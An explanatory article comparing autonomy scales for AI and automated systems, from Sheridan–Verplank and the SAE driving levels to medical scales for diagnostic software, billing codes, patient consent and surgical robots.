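# Levels of AI autonomy in medicine and in general use

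## What an autonomy level measures

An autonomy scale sorts machines into ordered levels by how much they do without a person. The most familiar scale, for cars, runs from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a human could. Medicine has several scales, some adapted from the one for cars, and they cover diagnostic software, surgical robots and agents that run on language models. Researchers have drawn up others for AI in general. Engineers and regulators use the levels as shorthand for what a product does and how much supervision it needs.

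The autonomy of an AI system is the extent to which its makers designed it to decide or act without a person's involvement. (This is unrelated to the older medical term "patient autonomy", which means a patient's right to make decisions about their own care.) *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives nearly the same definition for AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out several steps toward a goal using tools. But it refers to a "user" instead of a "person", and that user can be another AI system. An agent that checks every step with a second agent while no human is watching therefore has little autonomy by the paper's definition but a good deal by the first one.

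Official definitions vary too. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) collects several. The European Union's AI Act treats autonomy as the degree to which a system acts independently of people and can run without their intervention. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2005 reserves "fully autonomous" for a system that is expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention. But its levels also depend on how complex the mission is and how difficult the surroundings are. So one autonomy scale may grade only the human's part in the work, while another also grades how hard the work is.

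### Automation, capability, agency and risk

Automation means handing all or part of a task from a person to a machine. A program that measures the width of a tumour on a scan automates the measuring, but it has almost no autonomy if a radiologist has to start it, check the figure and decide what it means. A machine can also do a whole job without deciding anything. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a factory arm that assembles parts by a fixed sequence of motions, even when a part is missing, and places it at Level 0, no autonomy. The arm would rank higher on a scale that considered only whether a person was supervising it. There is no settled view of how much autonomy depends on making decisions and how much on working without supervision.

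Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone lets it do so unsupervised. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that performs well on benchmarks but must consult its user before each action, which makes it capable but low in autonomy. A weaker agent may run by itself because its job is simple and well bounded. They argue more broadly that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can choose how much to leave to the user even when the model, tools and environment are fixed. They illustrate this with different versions of a research agent given the same question about the economic impact of generative AI. In one version, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries and summarises on demand. In another, the agent plans and does the work itself, and the user can pause it or ask for changes but cannot take over the work. Capability still limits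 autonomy in practice, since few people would leave a system alone with work it cannot do.

Feng and colleagues use "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which for software depends heavily on tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background of an application, doing calculations that nobody supervises. Much of the literature uses "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, so readers have to check which one a given scale measures.

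As the unattended calculator suggests, autonomy is only loosely tied to risk, which is the likelihood and severity of harm. Cihon and colleagues count both impact and oversight as parts of autonomy. Impact comes from the actions an agent can take and the environment it can reach, while oversight covers how people direct and watch it. An agent that can only converse and one that can run any code on its host machine may have identical oversight, but the second can do far more damage. In medicine there is good reason to keep impact and oversight separate, because a tool can be dangerous without being autonomous. A scalpel in a surgeon's hand has no autonomy but can kill, and replacing the saline in an infusion pump with morphine raises the risk without making the pump more autonomous.

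### The roles a scale can grade

If a level describes the human's share of a task, the shares need names. Take a hospital patient who needs insulin. Someone, or something, has to do each of the following:

- set the goal (a target range for blood sugar);
- gather information (take the readings);
- choose (settle on a dose);
- approve (sign off the dose before it goes in);
- act (give the injection);
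- monitor (watch for signs that the dose was wrong);
- serve as fallback (take over when the equipment fails or meets a case it cannot handle).

A machine could take over any one of these and leave the rest. Scales differ in which ones they count. The driving standard leaves out goal-setting, because choosing a destination is not part of the driving task, whereas the highest level of Mirsky's scale describes agents that may generate and revise their own goals.

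The breadth of a system's operating domain, meaning the conditions its developers designed it to work in, is separate from all the roles. In medicine, these conditions include the patient group, the task and the site. Two programs can leave a clinician the same duties even if one works only for adults at a single eye clinic and the other works for anyone who walks into a hospital. A level based only on human duties would be the same for both.

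A coarser set of terms describes the human's position relative to a control loop. With a human *in the loop*, nothing takes effect until a person acts. With a human *on the loop*, the system proceeds unless the person watching it steps in. *Out of the loop* (or off the loop) means that nobody can intervene while the system works, though someone may read the log afterwards.

These labels can be misleading. Cihon and colleagues examined AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, which has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Even under "always", a developer can give the agent an automatic reply, so that it carries on after a delay if nobody answers. This is closer to a human on the loop than to the human in the loop that "always" suggests. A person may also converse with one agent while many sub-agents work under it with no human input. Cihon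 and colleagues leave open whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click. They suspect the answer depends on what kind of action follows the approval.

"Out of the loop" also has an older sense in the study of human performance, where it describes operators who have lost track of a process because a machine has been running it. This sense refers to a person's state of mind, so it can apply to someone whose official position is on the loop. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experimental study of a control task, considered whether intermediate levels of automation could reduce this problem by keeping the operator involved.

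### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Much of this goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report from the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles, particularly their arms and sensors. Divers were reaching their limits, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed without human help. The practical option was supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short stretches while a human plans, watches and steps in. One system at the laboratory let an operator record the motions for taking a nut off a bolt, run them by pressing a button and take back control by pulling on the stick.

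Whether such a machine counts as automated has no good yes-or-no answer. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were a reply to the popular notion that systems either were automated or were not. The list usually appears today in the condensed form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it:

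| Sheridan–Verplank level | What the computer does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking it or leaving it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion on approval | Approving |
| 6 | Acts unless stopped within a limited time | Vetoing |
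| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it decides to | Waiting for word |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Nothing |

The steps between levels differ in kind. From level 2 to level 4, the computer takes over more of the choosing. At level 5 it needs the operator's consent to act, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action, so a distracted operator no longer blocks it. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work and only its reporting changes. Critics objected that the list does not help a designer pick a level. Sheridan concedes this in his book but replies that the 1978 report was never meant to do so.

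### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a model in 2000 that was meant to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They started from the premise that automation changes the work left to people rather than just reducing it, so badly placed automation can create new coordination work for the operator.

They divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single number. The ten steps of 1978 mostly describe the third function. To choose a profile, a designer first considers the likely effects on human performance, then factors such as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

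Two devices on a hospital ward show what the profile adds. A monitor that automatically collects vital signs and computes a risk score, but leaves the decision and treatment to the staff, is high on the first two functions and low on the last two. A tablet dispenser is low on the first three, because a nurse reads the chart and selects the drug, and high on the fourth, because the machine counts and releases the tablets. A single number for each device would not show that the monitor does part of the nurse's thinking in advance, while the dispenser does none of it. However, a four-part profile is harder to print on a label or write into a rule. It also has no separate place for monitoring or for serving as fallback, the two duties on which the scale for cars depends.

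### The SAE levels for driving

SAE International, a standards body for the transport industries, first issued its driving automation scale, J3016, in January 2014. The latest edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels. They divide up the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, managing speed, watching the road and responding to it.

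| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Human | Limited |
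| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 1, the driver no longer does one of the two control jobs, steering or managing speed. At Level 2, the driver does neither, but still has to watch the road the whole time and correct the system. At Level 3, the driver can attend to something else, but has to be ready to drive when the system signals. Level 4 ends that standby duty because the system can bring the car to a safe stop on its own. This leaves the person with no duties inside the system's operating domain, the places and conditions in which it can drive. Level 5 removes the need for a human to drive outside that domain.

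A level applies to the driving feature that is switched on, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 4 on another. The scale excludes emergency braking and systems that only warn the driver, because they do not perform any of the driving for a sustained period.

The levels also refer to the role that the design gives the driver, whatever the driver actually does. In SAE's example, a motorist who stops watching the road with Level 1 cruise control on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. Such neglect can be fatal. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* recounts a crash in Jiangxi Province in October 2025 that killed a family of three. A driver using an assist mode had taken both hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds when the car ran into a stalled semi-trailer. The official investigation named over-reliance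 on the system and distracted driving as the primary causes.

The scale has changed little since 2014. SAE International (2016) clarified the lower levels but kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021) notes that the April 2021 edition, which replaced that of June 2018, also kept the six levels. SAE prepared the 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and terms for remote support among the main changes. In March 2026, SAE's catalogue showed no later edition, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) still refers readers to J3016 for the driving task.

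Even at the top of this scale, where the person in the car has no driving duties, someone elsewhere may still have to support the vehicle. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme run by an SAE affiliate, published guidance on training the remote assistants who support Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles (AVSC, 2026).

### Order without distance

Level numbers are ordinal, so they rank the levels but don't measure the distances between them. An SAE Level 4 feature ranks above a Level 2 feature because the human has fewer duties, but it is not twice as autonomous. The number is twice as large only because SAE started counting at 0. If it had started at 1, the same two features would be at Levels 5 and 3.

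Subtracting one level from another is meaningless for a similar reason. Going from SAE Level 0 to Level 2 relieves the driver of steering, accelerating and braking, while going from Level 2 to Level 4 relieves the driver of watching the road and being ready to take over. Both are a difference of two levels, but nothing in the definitions makes them equal.

Averaging levels is also unreliable, because the result depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one manufacturer has two features at Levels 2 and 4, and another has two at Level 3. Both average 3. If Level 4 were renamed "Level 10" and Level 5 "Level 11", the order of the levels would stay the same, but the first manufacturer's average would rise to 6 while the second's stayed at 3. It is still valid to count the features at each level or to check whether a feature is at Level 3 or above.

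Fractional levels have the same problem. City News Service reports that carmakers in China had advertised "L2.9 smart driving", and that the label is likely to lose its selling power under the mandatory national standards that the industry ministry released in 2026. At any given moment, a driver either has to watch the road or doesn't. The driver of an "L2.9" car does, so it is misleading to suggest that the car is nine-tenths of the way to Level 3.

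Parasuraman and colleagues rate four functions separately, so two devices can't always be ranked overall. The ward monitor, for example, is higher than the tablet dispenser on acquiring and analysing information but lower on implementing actions. The same number can also mean different things on different scales. At level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's list the computer makes a suggestion, while at SAE Level 4 the car needs no driver.

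## Scales for diagnostic and decision-support software

The SAE scale for cars starts from the physical job of driving, in which a person or a system must steer, brake and watch the road. Much medical software has no equivalent job. A program that reads a scan displays a mark, a number or a sentence, and a clinician may then order a biopsy, ask a colleague or ignore the result. Anyone designing an autonomy scale for such software must first decide which task to use in place of driving.

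Some scales grade the duties that the software leaves to the clinician, while others grade what the software produces or how far it affects the patient's understanding and choices. The same product can rank very differently depending on what the scale grades. IDx-DR, an American screening system, looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes. Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* describes how general practitioners can act on a positive finding and refer the patient to a specialist without interpreting the photographs of the retina. Because IDx-DR does all of the reading and none of the treatment, it ranks high on a scale that grades reading and low on one that grades physical intervention.

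### Grading the clinician's remaining duties

Developers and regulators usually call medical AI either assistive or autonomous. A clinician must interpret or approve an assistive system's output before it takes effect, while an autonomous system's conclusion or action takes effect without a clinician's prior review. In a 2020 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Bitterman, Aerts and Mak considered this division useful for settling liability and payment but too coarse for judging risk. They kept the two categories and divided them into five levels, modeled on the levels for cars. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short Harvard summary, describes the scale as intended to inform the regulation and clinical evaluation of medical AI.

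Their levels depend on three things that affect risk: who monitors the patient for medical events and responds to them, who is available as a backup decision-maker, and how narrow the software's intended medical domain, health-care system and patient population are. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* recommends grading on much the same basis.

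Levels 1 and 2 are assistive, and Levels 3 to 5 are autonomous. For example, a program that reads mammograms might mark a suspicious area at Level 1 and calculate a risk score at Level 2, but in both cases a radiologist decides what to do. At Level 3, the program decides whether to recommend a biopsy, with a clinician available as backup. At Level 4, it does so without backup. A Level 5 program would work without backup in any medical setting and on any group of patients.

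Levels 4 and 5 differ in operating domain, as they do on the SAE scale. The clinician has no duties at either level. Bitterman and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to achieve Level 5 safely in the near term, because they would have to repeat the clinical evaluation for each new medical domain and population. They also wanted developers to test software as an assistive tool before anyone evaluated it as an autonomous one.

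IDx-DR screens for a single disease, so it does not meet Bitterman and colleagues' condition about domain for Level 5. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* nevertheless puts it at the most advanced level, full automation, which is reasonable if the level describes how much of one imaging task the software has taken over. Bitterman and colleagues' scale was a proposal and rests on their own judgement. They also used it to apportion liability between clinicians and developers.

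*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) defines five levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 4, and illustrates each with a system that controls the dose of a drug. The scale is meant for safety engineers, who generally set stricter safety requirements as a system becomes more complex and autonomous, and so need a way to describe how autonomous a clinical system will be.

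| Festor level | What the AI does | What remains for the clinician | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything (standard care) | Human |
| 1 | Shows a recommendation | Deciding whether to look at it and whether to follow it | Human |
| 2 | Changes the dose | Checking continually and taking over if necessary | Human |
| 3 | Changes the dose and asks for help when it is uncertain | Answering requests for help | AI |
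| 4 | Changes the dose | Nothing, since there is no human backup | AI |

Level 0 is standard care. It is the baseline for measuring performance and safety, because AI is introduced to improve on standard care in some respect.

Festor and colleagues compare Level 1 AI to satellite navigation. A driver can ignore it and follow the road signs, and a clinical team should likewise be able to work without the AI. They conclude that the requirements on the AI can be quite low, because a malfunction should make little difference to whether the team decides correctly. This holds only if clinicians judge for themselves. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could lead clinicians to follow a wrong recommendation they were free to reject.

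At Level 2, the AI controls the treatment while an expert watches. Festor and colleagues place certain prototypes for the operating room at this level. In one type, software estimates the depth of sedation from the brain's electrical activity and adjusts the flow of anaesthetic. An anaesthetist sets the target amount of the drug in the patient's body, supervises throughout and can take control at any point. A system can be at Level 2 even if a nurse gives each dose, provided that the AI sets the dose and an expert continuously reviews it. Festor and colleagues assign Level 1 to software that detects strokes on brain scans and alerts physicians, because it only supports the physicians' decisions.

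At Level 3, a person no longer checks the AI's output continuously, so the AI has to recognise the cases it may get wrong. A person may take some time to respond to a request for help, so this level only suits treatments in which such a delay is acceptable. Festor and colleagues give the example of mechanical ventilators that adjust themselves to the patient to speed up weaning, the return to unaided breathing. At Level 4, the AI has to handle every situation within its scope without a human backup. In 2021, Festor and colleagues called this unrealistic for software that controls drugs and doubted that it would ever be desirable in health care.

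They also draw a distinction that their five levels do not capture. The anaesthesia system works toward a target that a clinician has set, whereas the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment system that members of the same group had developed, works out its own strategy for giving intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns a sequence of decisions that should produce the best total result over time. Most diagnostic AI instead uses supervised learning, in which software learns to reproduce correct answers from labelled examples, such as photographs of skin tumours.

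Safety evidence is harder to collect for the AI Clinician because sepsis has no agreed best treatment to compare its advice with. Researchers cannot let the software experiment on patients, and no simulator is realistic enough to use instead. A dose may also change blood pressure at once and harm the kidneys hours or days later, while the final outcome may not be known for weeks. Two systems at Festor Level 2 could therefore need very different evidence before a hospital could trust them.

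*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* grades similar duties in only three steps, for the purpose of interpreting European data-protection law. Assisting AI makes a suggestion that a health professional may adopt or not. For example, a doctor may look at a skin lesion and also at the software's classification of it as benign or malignant. A partially automated system makes the medical decision but prompts a human for input in certain cases. The third step is full automation.

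The dental scale is longer. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, argues that scales for cars and surgical robots do not suit dental practice, where AI is likely to take over triage, record-keeping and laboratory coordination before it works by itself in a patient's mouth. The six levels run as follows:

- L0: the dentist does all the work, with digital tools as passive instruments.
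- L1: the software helps with perception or efficiency, for example by marking findings on an X-ray or filling in a chart.
- L2: the software recommends, for example by assessing bone loss or drafting a crown, and the dentist approves or rejects.
- L3: the system carries out a predefined task after the dentist starts it, as when a robot guides an implant procedure along an approved path.
- L4: the system plans and runs a workflow of several steps, such as monitoring a patient's teeth, planning aligners and preparing their manufacture, while the dentist reviews it at set points.
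- L5: the system examines, decides and acts from start to finish within tight limits, as a mobile unit treating patients in a remote area might do one day.

Shujaat describes each level along five dimensions: what the system can do by itself, how much authority the dentist delegates, how people oversee it, where it may operate and how risky it is. When these dimensions point to different levels, the most advanced action the system may carry out determines its level. Shujaat assigns levels to individual tasks rather than whole devices. For example, in an implant system, the software that outlines the patient's anatomy for the dentist to confirm is at L2, while the robot that guides the procedure is at L3.

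The operating domain in this scale includes the period in which an action can still be undone. Software that plans a course of aligners poses a very different risk from software that prepares bone for surgery, even at the same level of autonomy, because a dentist can revise a plan more easily than restore bone. The conditions in which the system may operate become narrower as the dentist becomes less involved, so Shujaat's L5 has the most restricted domain of all, whereas SAE Level 5 and Bitterman Level 5 have no limits on where the system works.

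### Grading what the software produces

*How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (2021), by David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia, examines devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved up to February 2020. From 137 candidates, the researchers selected those that used machine learning and that their makers intended for clinicians to use in clinical tasks or decisions. They recorded each device's task, input, output and learning method, then assessed its level of autonomy and which stage of human information processing it automated. The assessment by stage resembles the approach of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who gave separate levels to the functions within a task.

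Lyell's scale has three levels, and Macquarie University gives an example of each. At the lowest level, "assistive", the device and the clinician do overlapping work. In breast-cancer screening, both look for possible cancers, and the clinician must decide whether to agree with the device's marks. At the "autonomous information" level, their work is separate. A device may quantify the heart's rhythm from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and the clinician uses the result to reach a diagnosis. At the "autonomous decision" level, the device supplies the decision itself, as IDx-DR does when it reports diabetic retinopathy.

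A device moves from the assistive level to the autonomous information level when the clinician stops doing the same task as the device. This matters for safety because a radiologist who has searched the image has an independent opinion to compare with the device's output, while a doctor who receives a finished measurement may have none. At the highest level, the clinician no longer has to make the decision, although either the device or the clinician may carry it out. An autonomous decision in Lyell's sense can therefore be information on a screen that has no effect until a doctor writes a referral.

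These three levels do not depend on the operating domain. Lyell treats the domain as a separate fact that clinicians need to know about a device, and gives the example of software for diagnosing adults, which is often unsuitable for children.

The American Medical Association (AMA) also grades output, but for payment purposes. It maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American physicians use to report their services. Anyone who wants a code for a service that uses AI has to describe what the software does, and *CPT Appendix S* provides the terms. The appendix sorts these services into three categories, the last of which has three levels.

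| AMA category | What the software produces | What the physician does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, without a derived score, index or classification | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A score, index, classification or other metric that differs in kind from the input | Uses it as one element of a wider judgement |
| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended definitive diagnosis or specific treatment | Implements or rejects it |
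| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will take effect unless someone stops it | May cancel it beforehand |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that the software starts automatically | Reviews performance and may intervene |

Software for insulin could occupy any of the three autonomous levels. At Level I it would recommend a new dose, and nothing would change until a physician agreed. At Level II it would announce the new dose and allow the physician a reasonable chance to cancel it. At Level III it would change the dose and go on doing so, while the physician checked over a series of changes whether the patient's blood sugar was staying within the target range. (Where the AMA refers to physicians, it also includes other qualified health-care professionals.)

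The word "autonomous" is misleading at AMA Level I. The AMA calls software at this level autonomous because it derives the findings and reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement. But the conclusion has no effect until a physician acts on it, so the same software is assistive by the usual medical definition. A hospital that read "autonomous" in a code's description could wrongly assume that no doctor had to review the result.

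The AMA does not define AI for this purpose. A rule-based expert system and a neural network get the same category if they produce the same outputs and those outputs play the same role in care. The categories also give little information about the machine's physical environment or the breadth of its operating domain, which would matter to a safety engineer but matter less to someone writing a billing code description.

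The AMA has had to revise the boundaries between these categories. According to *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*, from the AMA, a working group of the AMA's Digital Medicine Payment Advisory Group wrote the original content. The CPT Editorial Panel, which decides on codes, received it in 2021, and the AMA published it in 2022. In May 2026 the panel accepted a revision. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* describes several months of discussion with dozens of interested parties, including payers, medical societies and federal officials. Four years of applications had shown that people needed clearer boundaries, especially between assistive and augmentative software. Physicians also wanted to know when they had to interpret and report a result and when the output could stand by itself.

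In the earlier text, the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), assistive software "detects" clinically relevant data without analysis, and augmentative software "analyzes and/or quantifies" data. This distinction is hard to apply because a program can hardly detect a tumour in an image without analysing the image. The 2026 text bases the distinction on the output. Augmentative software has to produce a parameter that differs in kind from the input, and adding, averaging or measuring is not enough. The parameter should be equivalent to a metric already in clinical use or, if it is new, the developer should show that it affects how clinicians manage patients.

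Some services are still hard to classify under the revision. Assistive output may include phrases such as "risk for", while a risk score is augmentative, so the category can depend heavily on how a developer presents the same estimate. Some of the augmentative codes that the AMA added for 2025 are for measurements from ECGs and heart ultrasound, but similar services would qualify under the new wording only if their results amount to more than measurements.

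The change is larger for software that gives a probability of disease. In 2025 the AMA gave "likelihood of pathophysiology" (a disease process) as its example of a conclusion from autonomous software. In 2026 it listed "likelihood of" among the phrases that may appear in assistive output, and it expected autonomous software to establish a definitive diagnosis, recommend specific management or start treatment. The same output could therefore drop from the highest category to the lowest even if neither the software nor the physician's work changed.

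The autonomous levels changed less. Under the 2025 wording, Level II software initiates an option with an opportunity for override, but a physician may also have to act to implement it, which made Level II hard to distinguish from Level I. The revised Level II requires a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action before it takes effect. The revised Level III makes clearer that physicians must oversee the software's performance, even though they do not approve its individual actions.

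### Grading the effect on the patient

Most of these scales include patients only as the people whom the system diagnoses or treats. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) gives them a more active role by proposing four levels for deciding what a physician must tell a patient about AI. Chinese law requires physicians to explain a patient's condition and treatment, and to obtain explicit consent for surgery and for special examinations or treatments. Zhang, a legal scholar, argues that scales based on risk, algorithm maturity or human involvement do not settle what the physician must disclose. The proposed scale combines how independently the AI makes clinical decisions with how much it changes the relationship between doctor and patient.

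Zhang calls the lowest level "tool-type". It includes software that turns speech into medical records, and physicians need only mention its use as a routine part of the work. "Advisor-type" AI makes suggestions. At Beijing Tiantan Hospital, for example, a system examines CT scans of stroke patients, distinguishes bleeding from a blocked blood supply and estimates the probability that a haemorrhage will expand. A physician who uses such a system must disclose its involvement, explain why they accepted or rejected its suggestion, and record the reasons.

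"Collaborative" AI takes part throughout care. Zhang's example is an intensive-care system at Tianjin Haihe Hospital that issues an alert, draws up a risk chart and suggests an intervention. Once the physician confirms the plan, a smart pump delivers the drug. The physician must explain how the human and the AI reach a decision together and what remains uncertain. "Autonomous" AI, such as a highly automated surgical robot in defined circumstances, can complete the process without real-time human intervention. The patient must specifically authorise it beforehand, and the physician must still be able to stop it.

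Zhang's collaborative level is hard to reconcile with its example. In the legal analysis, the physician no longer makes the final decision at this level, but the pump at Haihe Hospital delivers nothing until a physician confirms the plan. Judged only by the physician's duties, the system is closer to an adviser. It ranks higher because it is involved in more of the patient's care and gives the physician more to explain.

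Putting two variables on one scale also assumes that they rise together, which they may not. A program that transcribes a consultation makes no clinical decisions, but some patients may speak less freely if they know that a machine is recording them. The program would then have low decisional autonomy but a greater effect on the relationship, a combination that fits none of Zhang's four levels.

The scale by Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, concerns patients who are deciding whether to have an operation. It grades the AI's function by how far an error could affect what the patient understands or chooses. It has five levels:

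1. The AI edits language in the background, for instance by simplifying text for a clinician to approve.
2. It provides fixed material for patients, such as a leaflet in plain language.
3. It answers patients' questions interactively.
4. It gives an estimate for the individual patient, such as the risk of a complication.
5. It influences the treatment choice, for instance by ranking the options, or attempts to take over part of the consent process.

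Koliou and colleagues illustrate the scale with an imaginary tool for patients considering bowel surgery. At first the tool only displays an approved leaflet, which makes it Level 2. Its developers then add a chatbot that uses the leaflet to answer questions, which raises the tool to Level 3. The tool reaches Level 4 when the chatbot passes on risk estimates from a separate prediction model, and Level 5 when it ranks treatments. The most influential function in actual use determines the level. Having a clinician review the output may reduce the risk, but it does not lower the level.

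This scale differs from a scale of autonomy mainly because software can rank higher while involving more human supervision. A Level 3 chatbot composes its answers as the patient asks questions, whereas a clinician has to interpret a Level 4 risk estimate for the patient. The estimate ranks higher because a wrong number can do more to distort the patient's choice than a poor explanation of a general leaflet. Level 5 also includes software that tries to assess whether a patient can consent, or to give the final authorisation for surgery. Koliou and colleagues include these functions to rule them out, and they do not regard the top of the scale as a goal.

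The studies reviewed show why even the lower levels need safeguards. Researchers in South Korea used the language model GPT-4o to edit seven consent forms for liver surgery. The forms became easier to read, but specialists rated the descriptions of risk lower than before. Level 1 therefore requires, among other things, an approved source text and a check that the edited version keeps its meaning.

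At the other end of the scale, researchers in a randomised study gave 376 people in the United Kingdom the same transcript of a consent conversation, but attributed it to an AI, a junior doctor or a surgeon. Although 87.6% judged the AI-supported consent valid, satisfaction was 59.5%, compared with more than 93% when the supposed speaker was human. The study measured public attitudes to an imaginary case, so it could not establish whether an AI can judge if a real patient has understood the operation and is agreeing freely, which Koliou and colleagues insist a clinician must assess.

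### Use on real systems

Only two of these scales have been used extensively on real products. Lyell and colleagues assessed devices that the FDA had already approved, so their levels had to fit the products then on the market. Their search ended in February 2020, before language models became common in health care, so their study does not show how well the three levels would suit a chatbot that does several jobs in one conversation.

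The AMA's categories have been in use longer. When the panel first received them in 2021, there was one code for a service classified as AI. By the time of the 2026 revision, the panel had accepted 43 for code years up to 2028, in fields including cardiology, cancer, eye disease and insulin dosing. This shows that a committee can use the categories to make decisions, but not that two reviewers working separately would make the same decision. The complaints that led to the revision suggest that reviewers sometimes found the categories difficult to apply.

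The other scales rest mainly on their authors' judgement. Festor and colleagues assigned levels to a few existing systems to explain their definitions, and Zhang did the same with hospital systems in China. Shujaat drew on earlier scales and regulatory principles, and included a checklist for assigning levels but called it preliminary. Koliou and colleagues reviewed 53 publications and agreed on the levels among themselves, with informal comments from one outside expert. They did not use a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts answers rounds of questions until their views converge or clearly differ.

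Researchers could test a scale directly by having several people independently assign levels to the same set of systems and measuring how often they agree. Shujaat lists this as future work, as do Koliou and colleagues. Agreement would not show that the levels are useful, so researchers would also have to test whether a hospital that matched its safeguards to the levels caught more errors than one that did not.

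| Scale | Number of levels | What it grades | How it was made | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | 5 | Monitoring and response, backup, breadth of domain | Authors' proposal, adapted from driving | Regulation and clinical evaluation |
| Festor and colleagues | 5 (0–4) | Who decides, who watches and whether there is a backup | Authors' proposal, illustrated with clinical systems | Safety assurance |
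| Lyell and colleagues | 3 | What the device contributes to a clinical decision | Analysis of FDA-approved devices | Understanding how devices support clinicians; safer use |
| AMA | 5 (two categories and three autonomous levels) | The software's output and its role in care | Working group, then revision after consultation and four years of use | Describing services for billing codes |
| *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* | 3 | How far the medical decision is automated | Legal interpretation | Applying data-protection law |
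| Shujaat | 6 (L0–L5) | Mainly the actions that a dentist delegates | Single author's proposal, adapted from earlier scales | Governance of dental AI |
| Zhang | 4 | Decisional autonomy and effect on the doctor–patient relationship | Single author's legal analysis | Deciding what physicians must disclose, and liability |
| Koliou and colleagues | 5 | Influence on a patient's understanding and choice | Literature review and agreement among the authors | Matching safeguards to functions in surgical consent |

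## Scales for surgical and other medical robots

Surgical robots resemble cars more than diagnostic software does, because they do physical work that a person and a machine can share. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed the six-level scale that most later work builds on. It noted that cars had defined levels of automation while medical robots had none, and offered its scale as "one possible framework" to start a discussion.

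| Yang level | What the robot does | The authors' example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No autonomy | Follows the user's commands | A remotely operated robot that scales the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1, Robot assistance | Guides or supports a person who has continuous control | Virtual fixtures, which are software limits on where an instrument can move |
| 2, Task autonomy | Carries out a specific task that a person starts | Suturing along a line that the surgeon indicates |
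| 3, Conditional autonomy | Generates strategies, from which a person selects or approves one | A powered artificial leg that responds to the wearer's wish to move |
| 4, High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates while a senior surgeon supervises |
| 5, Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human needed | A robot surgeon, which the authors called science fiction |

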